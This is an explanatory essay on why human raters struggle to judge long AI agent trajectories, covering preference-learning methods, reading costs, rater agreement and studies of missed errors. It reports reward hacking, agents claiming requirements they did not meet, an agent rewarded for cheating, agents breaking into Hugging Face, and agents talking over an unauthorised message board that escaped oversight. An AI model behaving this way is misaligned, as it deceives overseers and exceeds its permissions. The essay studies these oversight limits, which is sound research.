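# Why human raters cannot reliably judge long multi-step agent trajectories

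## What a human rater is asked to judge

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It can run commands, open web pages, edit files or click through an app, and it picks each action after reading the result of the last one. Developers improve agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. When developers first trained language models to act, they based the rewards on human judgements of which output in a pair was better. But for agents that work for hours, developers now mostly use programs that check the result and compute the reward. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, the vast majority of agent training relies on verifiers that use test suites to decide whether the agent completed its task.

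A common explanation for the change is that people cannot reliably judge long, multi-step attempts. This explanation combines several claims about people with a claim about what caused the change. To separate them, we first need to look at what raters do, which has varied greatly between projects.

### Trajectories, traces and two kinds of reward

A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's actions and the observations it received during one attempt at a task. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, writes it as $\tau = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_T, o_T)$, where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ is what the environment returned. For example, an agent fixing a software bug might open a file and receive its contents, edit a line, run the tests and read the failure message. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a single coding task may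 involve dozens of file reads, shell commands and reasoning steps, and an agent processing a loan application might make hundreds of calls to other software. Some of those calls may come from sub-agents that the main agent has given part of the work. The trajectory then branches, and *TrajectoryDB* (2026) describes it as a tree of sessions.

A trace is the human-readable record of a trajectory. *When to Intervene?* (2026) defines it as the time-ordered record of the agent's actions, observations and, where available, reasoning. A rater judges the trace and cannot directly observe the trajectory or the state of the world afterwards. If an agent runs a command that deletes a folder and prints nothing, the trace contains one short line and does not show what was in the lost files. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), conventional software-tracing frameworks do not fully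 capture changes in external state.

In a human comparison, a rater states which of two outputs or trajectories is better. People cannot make comparisons fast enough to score every attempt an agent makes in training, so developers train a reward model to predict the human judgements and use its score as the reward. An environment-verified reward needs no such model because a program checks the result or the final state of the task, for example by running tests, matching an answer or querying a database. *Explorer-Zero* formalises this with a deterministic verifier that assigns $R(x, \tau) \in \{0, 1\}$ to a completed trajectory $\tau$ on task $x$, and training maximises the average of $R$. This definition allows the verifier to ignore every step except the last.

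### How comparisons become a reward

The standard method for learning from human comparisons predates language-model agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used simulated robots and Atari games to study how to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula, such as a robot's backflip. The agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so having a person supply every reward would have taken far too long. Instead, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and a learned function supplied the reward for the rest.

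Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible. In the second, software cuts pairs of short segments out of the agent's trajectories and shows them to a rater as video clips. The rater picks the left clip, the right clip, a tie or "can't tell". The software discards "can't tell" answers and stores every other answer as a triple $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)$. The first two entries are the clips themselves. The third holds a weight for each clip, written $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$: the preferred clip gets 1 and the other 0, or each gets one half for a tie. The third process fits a reward function $\hat r$ to all the answers stored so far. As the agent changes, raters see new kinds of behaviour. When raters instead made all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing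 Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced very long volleys.

To fit $\hat r$, the authors needed a rule that turns rewards into predicted human choices. They used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, and applied it to the rewards summed over each clip:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

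The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. Equal sums give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings determining the predicted chance that one beats the other.

Training then looks for the $\hat r$ that makes the recorded answers least surprising, by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

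$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)} \Big( \mu(1) \log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2) \log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

A rater's answer adds about 0.05 to the loss if the function gave the chosen clip a 95% probability, and about 3 if it gave that clip 5%.

Raters sometimes press the wrong key. The plain formula would treat such a mistake on an obvious pair as nearly impossible, so the mistake would distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that human error does not shrink to zero however obvious the better clip is. The predicted probability becomes $0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$, which stays between 5% and 95%. The assumed 10% is the same for every pair. That seems reasonable for clips of a walking robot, but it would poorly describe raters who make more errors as the material gets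 longer.

The formula sums the rewards for every step in a clip, but the rater gives only one answer about the whole clip, so the fitting procedure has to infer which moments led to that answer. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which still uses clip comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model, points out that comparisons constrain only the relative order of clips and do not determine a unique reward for each step. Robotics clips in the 2017 experiments covered 15 to 60 timesteps, and hundreds of answers about different clips narrowed the range of possible step rewards. One comparison between two attempts of several hundred steps each barely narrows it.

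### The length of the clip

The 2017 experiments were small by today's standards. Raters judged clips of 1 to 2 seconds and took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer. They were contractors with no expertise in the subject, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. With 700 answers, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward on all eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari were more mixed. With 5,500 human answers per game, the agent learned a good deal in most games but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The estimated cost of an Atari run was about \$36 for labour, at the US minimum wage, and about \$25 for computing.

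They also varied how much the rater saw. Longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond that point, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and the researchers chose the shortest clips for which this held. The finding is often relevant to arguments about agents, but it comes from clips a few seconds long in which raters judged whether a robot moved to the right. It doesn't show that judging time would stay proportional for an hour of material. Even if it did, twice the material would take twice as long to judge and yield less than twice the information.

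The instructions to the contractors narrowed the task further. Raters of the robot clips were told, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip," and raters of the game clips were told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Christiano and colleagues also changed the goal where part of it was invisible. The standard robotics tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints, but they removed this penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. That is a sensible fix in a simulator, but someone whose agent has overwritten a configuration file without reporting it would want the evaluation to include effects the rater cannot see.

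Cutting attempts into clips creates another problem, because a clip can end before the consequences of its actions appear. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate this with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but the researchers suspect that most people would choose the second. They propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. They tested this with 1,812 preferences from 50 people about a small delivery game on a grid. The regret model predicted the answers with a loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin flip.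 The gap is modest, and with enough data both models led to near-optimal play, but it suggests that raters guess at what happens after a clip ends.

Judging full trajectories removes the guesswork. The two models of preference coincide if both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end, and actions have predictable results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) elicits preferences over full trajectories for this reason, although its preferences are simulated. But people take a long time to compare full trajectories.

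Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, put the trade-off into a formula. Suppose an evaluator can view $N$ steps in total, in segments of length $L$. With probability $1-\delta$, the error in estimating how good the agent's behaviour is stays below

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

Here $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much less later rewards count, and $\nu$ is the evaluator's largest possible error in judging what happens after the segment ends. Longer segments shrink the last term, because the evaluator has less left to guess. They also enlarge the term with the square root, because the same viewing budget covers fewer segments. In the paper's experiments on a simulated running robot, the best segment length rose with the budget, as the formula predicts.

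Assmus and colleagues, however, generated the preferences from the environment's true reward, so no person judged anything. The formula also has no term for an evaluator who misreads the segment, so it assumes that someone who views 500 steps takes them in as accurately as someone who views five. The paper remarks that people would find it hard to compare hours-long recordings of driving, which is plausible, but it does not test this.

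### From clips to finished answers

When OpenAI researchers carried the recipe over to language, they dropped the sum. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had people compare two summaries of the same Reddit post and trained a reward model $r_\theta(x, y)$ that gives a whole summary $y$ of post $x$ a single score. If the rater prefers $y_i$ to $y_{1-i}$, the loss is

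$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_i) - r_\theta(x, y_{1-i})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ now stands for the logistic function. This is the same model of choice with the entire text treated as one step. It suits summaries, which in this project ran to fewer than 48 tokens, or a few dozen words. The rater can read everything the model produced.

That stopped being true with WebGPT, an early browsing agent. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions using a text-based browser. In up to 100 actions, the model could search, follow links, scroll, and quote passages from the pages it visited. It then wrote an answer that drew on the quotes.

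Raters compared two finished answers to the same question, each with its quoted references, but were not asked to judge the browsing behind them. A rater first flagged the question if it made no sense. For each answer, the rater read the text and its references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked each claim for relevance and for how well the references supported it. The rater then scored the pair on several criteria and gave a final rating of overall usefulness. Most of these steps were optional most of the time, and training used only the final rating, reduced to better, worse or equal. The reward model gave its score once, at the end of an episode, so a search or click affected the reward only through the answer it led to.

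The project collected 21,548 comparisons at an average of about 10 minutes each, or roughly 3,600 hours of work. The contractors generally had at least an undergraduate degree. Two contractors agreed 73% of the time, and a contractor and a researcher agreed 74% of the time, counting a tie against a definite preference as half an agreement. A comparison that had taken seconds in 2017 now took minutes, and the time required has kept rising. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), experts needed 68 minutes per case to compare pairs of plans and code for evaluating agents.

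Nakano and colleagues required references because checking facts from scratch would have required every rater to do independent research, which they considered difficult and subjective. Raters can more easily judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true, and they agree more often because they can follow a clearer procedure. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that this procedure rewards a model for picking references that raters find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They also found that raters had trouble spotting subtle fabrications, so they did not directly test whether WebGPT produces fewer of them than GPT-3.

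Raters could safely ignore WebGPT's browsing because the model could do little more than send search queries and follow existing links. The WebGPT paper considers what might happen if a model could also fill in forms. It could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and if it ever discovered this tactic, training would probably reinforce it. A rater who sees only the answer and the quote would have no reason to object. Today's agents edit files, send messages and change databases as part of their ordinary work, so judging only the finished product misses much more than it did in 2021.

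### Three jobs and three standards

Raters of agents do at least three different jobs, and evidence about one of them often turns up in arguments about another.

A verdict is a judgement of whether a whole attempt succeeded or failed. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students gave verdicts on 931 recorded attempts by phone-operating agents, using video playback and screenshots of each step. Two to four students judged each attempt, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time.

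A rater who compares two attempts ranks them without judging whether either succeeded. If both failed, the rater can still prefer one, and the reward model then learns which failure people like better. Adding a constant to both sums in the Bradley-Terry formula leaves the predicted probability unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot show what score counts as success.

Error localisation means naming the step at which a failed attempt went wrong. *TrajAudit* (2026), which deals with coding agents, formally separates this task from deciding whether the attempt failed, which it leaves to acceptance tests. A rater can sometimes reach a verdict from the final state alone, for example by opening the finished spreadsheet, but localising an error nearly always requires reading the steps. Even if people prove bad at finding the faulty step in a long trace, they may therefore still be good at telling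 whether the job got done, and that weakness does not affect a training method that uses only verdicts.

"Reliable", like "judge", can mean several things. Judgements can be affordable, meaning that people can supply as many as training needs at a workable price and speed. They can be consistent, meaning that another rater would give the same labels, or correct, meaning that the labels fit the facts. The 2017 comparisons were affordable, and WebGPT's 73% measures consistency.

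When two raters disagree about a two-way choice that has a right answer, one of them must be wrong, so the 73% agreement in WebGPT implies that raters err in at least 13.5% of cases on average (roughly, given how WebGPT counted ties). The error rate could be far higher, because both raters can make the same mistake. In an earlier summarisation project, labelers gave high ratings to summaries that researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues set out to improve on that project, and with closer training and supervision, their labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the labelers had about matched them, but this doesn't show that the researchers' judgments were correct. Similarly, a deterministic test suite gives the same result every time and may still accept wrong work.

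### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms in place, the claim that human limits forced the change in training comes apart into six premises and a conclusion.

1. Cost: reading a long trajectory takes so much time that people cannot supply as many judgements as training needs.
2. Attention: people who do read a long trace miss errors that are there to see.
3. Disagreement: raters who judge the same trajectory often give different labels, which weakens the training signal.
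4. Expertise: on difficult tasks, the available raters do not know enough to tell a right result from a wrong one.
5. Unseen effects: agents change things that the trace and the final output do not show.
6. Late outcomes: some consequences appear only after the rater has given a judgement.
7. Conclusion: because of these limits, developers replaced human comparisons with environment-verified rewards when they trained agents for long tasks.

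The premise about cost concerns whether human rating is affordable, the one about disagreement concerns whether it is consistent, and the other four concern whether it is correct. Two of those four, unseen effects and late outcomes, also cause problems for a program that inspects only the final state when the agent stops, so they favour automatic checks only where the program inspects something the rater cannot. The conclusion could be false even if all six premises were true. Developers might have switched to automatic checks anyway, because the checks were cheaper even on tasks that people judge well, or because the models in training learned to exploit the reward models that stood in for human raters.

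## What it costs to read a trajectory

The premise about cost depends on how long raters spend on each trace, which few studies report. The studies that do report it gave raters different tasks, and none asked only for a verdict or a comparison, which is all a reward requires. We can still make a rough estimate from their figures if we account for what each rater had to do.

### About half an hour per trace

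*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gave annotators the most thorough of these jobs. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging reviewed 148 traces of agents that either searched the web to answer questions or fixed bugs in real software projects. An annotator went through a trace span by span, where a span is the record of one call to a model or a tool. For every error, the annotator marked the span, chose a category, quoted the evidence, described the problem and rated its impact, then scored the whole trace from 1 to 5 on reliability, security, instruction adherence and planning. This took an average of 30 minutes for a web-search trace and 40 for a bug-fixing trace. The pay was \$12.66 per trace, or roughly \$19 to \$25 an hour.

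*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites TRAIL for a higher estimate of about two hours per bug-fixing trace, which includes quality control. Machine-learning researchers checked the annotations in four rounds, and the published totals of 110 and 120 minutes are consistent with a first reading of 30 to 40 minutes plus four 20-minute checks. Few people would check a training label four times, so 30 to 40 minutes is the better starting point. But the annotators did not look up anything outside the trace, which Deshpande and colleagues note would have taken longer.

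Finding a single decisive mistake takes about as long as listing all of them. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts read logs of failed attempts by teams of agents. For each log, they named the agent responsible, picked the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and explained the choice. If an agent had used a browser, the expert had to visit the same websites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or 84.3 hours in total. They split 184 annotation tasks equally, so each task took about 27 minutes on average. They also discussed uncertain cases and checked one another's work. If the hours include that time, the first reading of each log took less than 27 minutes on average.

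Pisupati and colleagues reduced the raters' work by having model judges first flag steps that looked wrong. Three data scientists with over ten years of experience then decided only whether each flag was correct and well explained. They needed about 20 minutes per trajectory for customer-service agents and 30 minutes for agents writing data-analysis code. Checking errors that a model has already flagged may save about a quarter or a third of the time, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

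The experts in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* spent 68 minutes per case, apparently the highest figure of all, but most of that time was not spent on traces. Their instructions set aside 15 to 20 minutes for reviewing the agent, including its source code and traces, and 40 to 60 minutes for reading the two evaluation plans they were comparing and the code for each.

### Longer traces

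The annotators in TRAIL cannot have read every word of the traces. Bug-fixing traces averaged about 617,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in their raw file format, and web-search traces about 287,000. If a token is three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, an average bug-fixing trace would take about 31 hours to read, whereas the annotators took 40 minutes. They probably skimmed, but the format also explains part of the gap, because raw logs are full of identifiers and settings and can repeat the earlier conversation with every new model call.

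Bug-fixing traces averaged about 33 spans and web-search traces about 8, yet annotators spent only a third more time on the bug-fixing traces. The time per span fell from 3.6 minutes to 1.2. In the 2017 robot experiments, by contrast, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The spans in bug-fixing traces may have been easier to judge, or annotators may have given each span less attention when there were more of them. We can't tell which from the averages alone.

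The agents in TRAIL ran on o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models from early 2025, and newer records can be much longer. The 20 agents in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* produced traces of 145 events on average, and the agent with the longest traces averaged 356. If an event takes as long to judge as a span, a 356-event trace would take more than seven hours at the faster of TRAIL's two rates. In an extreme case from July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. At the same rate, one person would need about 360 hours, or nine working weeks, to review them.

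These extrapolations are crude and overstate the reading time, since a rater facing 17,600 actions would skip most of them. The measured averages understate it. Zhang and colleagues left out most of one benchmark's tasks for one agent system because the system's long logs were too complex to annotate, so the half-hour average partly reflects traces that researchers thought short enough to read.

### A worked budget

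A hypothetical training run makes 1,000 updates to an agent, each based on 512 attempts, which gives 512,000 trajectories. People could rate all of them, or they could compare 20,000 pairs, reading 40,000 trajectories, and a reward model trained on their answers could score the rest. The table prices both options twice, first at TRAIL's rates with 35 minutes per trace, then for much longer traces that need an expensive expert.

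| Reading time and pay | People rate all 512,000 trajectories | People make 20,000 comparisons for a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 35 minutes, \$12.66 per trace | 299,000 hours, \$6.5 million | 23,000 hours, \$0.5 million |
| 5 hours, \$100 per hour | 2.56 million hours, \$256 million | 200,000 hours, \$20 million |

The comparisons cost about a thirteenth as much because people read only 40,000 of the trajectories. The saving grows with the length of the training run, because the reward model can score a million more attempts without anyone reading them. A rich laboratory could pay \$20 million, and perhaps even \$256 million for an important model, so cost alone does not rule out human judgement.

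Several of the inputs could be wrong. The figure of 20,000 comparisons is close to the number used for WebGPT, where each took about 10 minutes, but comparing two long attempts gives little information about individual steps, so the reward model might need many more. Labour might also be cheaper. In *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated users, trained annotators earned 50 RMB an hour, or about \$7. At that wage, rating all 512,000 trajectories would cost about \$2 million, if people with roughly a year of data annotation experience could do the work. If raters gave only a verdict, and that took five minutes, all the hours in the first row would fall to a seventh of the figures shown.

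Even at the cheaper rates, reading trajectories can cost far more than producing them. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of traces from AI systems doing scientific tasks, contains 558 trajectories that cost about \$340 in model access and computing, or 61 cents each. Reading one at TRAIL's rate would cost about 20 times as much. The team plans to have three experts score a sample of 120. A laboratory that could afford human ratings would still have a strong reason to look for something cheaper.

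### Delay, raters and fresh labels

Hiring more raters does not shorten the time one person needs to read a trace. If people rate every attempt directly, that reading time delays training, because the agent has to be updated before it can make the next batch of attempts. Suppose the laboratory has 512 raters, one for each attempt in a batch. Every update then waits 35 minutes for its ratings, and 1,000 updates take 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour days. If a trace takes five hours to read, the same run takes 625 working days, and 512 experts have to be available throughout.

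The measured studies were much smaller. Each had three or four raters, and the first reading of all the traces in TRAIL took about 80 hours. The option in the table that needs the fewest hours would take about 290 times as long. A laboratory could presumably recruit people to read short web-search traces, but it is harder to find hundreds of experts who can follow a five-hour trace in an unfamiliar codebase, and higher pay would not immediately increase the number of such experts.

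A reward model removes the wait by scoring each attempt immediately, but it learned from the trajectories of an earlier version of the agent. As training continues, the agent begins to do things no rater has seen, and the reward model has to extrapolate. If it overrates some new behaviour, training makes that behaviour more common. The Pong agent's very long volleys were an early example. The remedy is to collect fresh comparisons throughout training, which was practical in 2017, when a rater could make each one in a few seconds.

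Labels take longer to collect when traces are long. Say the laboratory divides its 20,000 comparisons into ten rounds of 2,000 and employs 100 raters. At 35 minutes per trace, a round takes each rater about 23 hours, or three working days. At five hours per trace, a round takes 25 working days, and ten rounds take about a year. Training can continue in the meantime, as it did in 2017, but the labels describe an agent that is five weeks out of date. With 1,000 raters, a round would take two and a half days, so the delay depends largely on how many qualified people the laboratory can find.

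How often an agent needs new labels is uncertain. The studies of reading time collected labels once, for evaluation or diagnosis, and did not train agents on them. Delay would be a minor problem if 20,000 comparisons stayed useful through a whole run. But if the agent changed so much that labels became outdated within days, even a well-funded laboratory would struggle to label five-hour traces fast enough. A program that checks the final state can be rerun on the new agent's attempts without anyone reading them, though it may have its own faults.

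### Reading less

People can rate a sample of trajectories instead of reading them all, as researchers already do when they study agents. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of scientific agents. Experts annotated 773 of the traces from start to finish, while a language model did the main labelling of reasoning steps. A sample is a good way to estimate how often an agent does something. About 1,000 randomly chosen traces are enough to estimate a percentage to within three points, with 95% confidence, however many traces there are in total.

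But training needs a score for each attempt it learns from. If people read only a sample, the other attempts either go unused or need a score from something else, such as a reward model. The cheaper option in the budget already works this way, with people reading about 8% of the trajectories. Sampling lowers the cost, but training still needs fresh labels.

Samples also miss rare behaviour. Suppose an agent cheats in one attempt out of 1,000. A random sample of 773 traces would have a 46% chance of containing no cheating. Over 512,000 attempts, the agent would cheat about 512 times, and each time it might receive a high reward that makes later cheating more likely. Raters could read suspicious traces instead of a random sample, but a person or program would first have to identify them.

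People could also rate short segments. This worked for walking robots, where a clip of a second or two shows most of what a rater needs. But a step in an agent's work often makes sense only if the rater knows the earlier steps. Deleting a folder is harmless if the agent made a copy 50 steps before, and a rater who sees only the deletion cannot know that. In *Counsel*, raters judged only the steps that a model had flagged, but they could see the full trajectory and still took 20 to 30 minutes per trajectory. Some trajectories had several flags, so the time per flag was lower, but it was still more than a few seconds.

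Raters would save even more time by ignoring the trace and judging only the finished product, as WebGPT's raters did. If a task ends in a short report or a working web page, a person may need only a few minutes to judge it, whether the agent took 20 steps or 2,000. Reading time is therefore an argument against human ratings only when the finished product is itself long or when a good-looking result can hide bad conduct along the way.

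### When output outruns review

At one software company, even finished work began to arrive faster than people could review it carefully. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, and output per engineer had roughly doubled.

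The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled too. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review. People who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. They were reviewing finished changes, which are usually much shorter than the trajectories that produced them, and they had colleagues who could explain the code. The study covers a single firm, whose developers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues are cautious about how much of the extra output AI caused.

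The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, and so did the number of fixes after merging. Perhaps the automated reviewers were good enough that the firm lost little when people read less. But an engineer reverses a change only after someone has noticed a problem, so hidden faults would leave these numbers unchanged for a while. The study shows that people reviewed less thoroughly as volume grew, but it gives no clear evidence that the code got worse as a result.

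The investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered a much larger record. OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research to examine how its agents had behaved between July 7 and July 13, 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200. They worked in separate sandboxes (isolated computer environments) but communicated through an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (METR, 2026). At one minute per item, one person would need almost 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read these. Reading the transcripts of what each agent did in its own sandbox would take additional time.

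The investigators first arrived at OpenAI on July 29 and published their report four weeks later. Seven or eight people reading full time could only just have read the messages and files in that time, again at a minute each. But the investigators were still collecting the record. They returned to OpenAI on August 5 and 6 to clarify how it had put the data together, and again on August 15 and 16, when OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts. OpenAI eventually shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, according to Redwood Research, and raised the usual limits on model use so the investigators could analyse them quickly.

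The investigators used AI agents to classify and analyse most of this material. In posts archived by the newsletter The Code, the investigators describe the results as often incomplete, wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, even though the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents under study. A single analysis agent could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts at once. The investigators tried to check the most important claims by hand, but relied on the agents' reports for much of the rest.

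## Why people miss errors when they read a trace

Even if reading a trace cost nothing, people could still miss errors in what they read.

Most steps in a trace are routine, such as opening files, loading pages or repeating searches, and only a few decide the outcome. In *When to Intervene?*, annotators marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 traces of agents browsing the web and editing documents, or about 1.1 per trace. Agents also correct some of their own mistakes, so a rater who finds an error still has to work out whether it affected the outcome.

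Raters have little time for each step of a long trace. The failed attempts collected in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) average 156 steps, so a rater who spends 20 minutes on a trace of that length has under 8 seconds per step. In practice, raters skim and stop where something looks odd, which works only if the bad step stands out. A rater who instead chose 20 of the 156 steps blindly and gave each a full minute would have a 13% chance of including any particular step.

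Some bad steps stand out, such as a crash or a rejected command, but others look like the steps around them. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents had to identify an American character actor. One agent was supposed to confirm that a candidate was an actor. It described him in its reasoning as a software engineer, then answered yes. A person skimming the exchange would see a sensible question, a confirmation and a final answer that happened to be correct.

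### Three studies of a web agent

A sensible-looking process can make people less careful. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a computer-use agent, which operates a browser, runs code and edits files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. They used Magentic-UI, which shows the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

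In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any point. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical problems, person and agent together got 1 of 9 wrong when putting a pizza in an online cart, 5 of 10 when listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and 10 of 12 when working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In the pizza error, the participant believed a log that did not match the browser.

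The errors were often small. In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the appetiser section, although its heading was visible. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Another saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

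These figures describe the joint result, so we cannot tell from them what share of errors people overlooked. Some participants saw a problem and accepted it, and others saw one but could not fix it.

The second study came closer to a rater's job. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, decided whether the agent's answer to a finished task was correct. They could always open the full trace, and they also had one of three summaries that the researchers had prepared by hand: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to screenshots, or a "specification" that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed.

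Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each percentage is based on about two dozen judgements, so the difference between the flowchart and the specification is only six judgements. Each type of summary also had its own tasks, and the tasks for the specification may have been easier.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained in writing that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows the order of the steps but not how well the agent carried out each one. If an agent visits the right page but misreads it, the flowchart looks the same as if it had read the page correctly.

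### A faster display with as many misses

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the trace. Clicking on a requirement took the reader to the steps and screenshots behind it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had a soft limit of 5 minutes per answer.

The paper reports the differences as Hedges' $g$, which measures the gap between two averages in units of the spread of the results:

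$$g = J \cdot \frac{\bar x_{\text{new}} - \bar x_{\text{ordinary}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual results typically lie from their average. $J$ is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the fact that small samples tend to exaggerate differences. By convention, a $g$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For example, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer were 41 seconds faster with the new display. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the ratio is −0.67, and $g$ is −0.65 after the correction.

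| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new display and 35 with the ordinary one. The published averages also imply that both extra correct judgements were about right answers that people had wrongly rejected with the ordinary display. Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They found errors faster with the new one but did not find more of them, and they were more confident about the ones they missed.

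The checklist may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers filled it in from the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick next to requirements the agent wrongly claimed to have met.

With only 12 participants, these results are uncertain. The interval for time includes zero improvement, and the interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. Participants could also use a web browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. The study gives no clear sign that people judged better with a display they found helpful, but it doesn't show that redesign is useless.

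With the ordinary display, participants accepted 46% of wrong answers and rejected only 8% of right ones. If verdicts like these served as rewards, an agent could still learn from them, because right answers would be rewarded twice as often as wrong ones. But the wrong answers that earned rewards would tend to be those with a reasonable-looking process, so training would make that kind of error more common.

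### Silent and visible failures

People also miss errors in work that is short enough to read in full. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some skipped checks on purpose when little was at stake. Others did not notice that they had stopped paying attention until something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist.

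The researchers then had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each use a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, its code had a silent defect that the automatic checks missed. In the remaining two, its code had an obvious defect that made the checks fail. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

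Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily identified the visible failures, but the study's design made this almost certain, because a comment pointed to the problem and nobody could move on until the checks passed.

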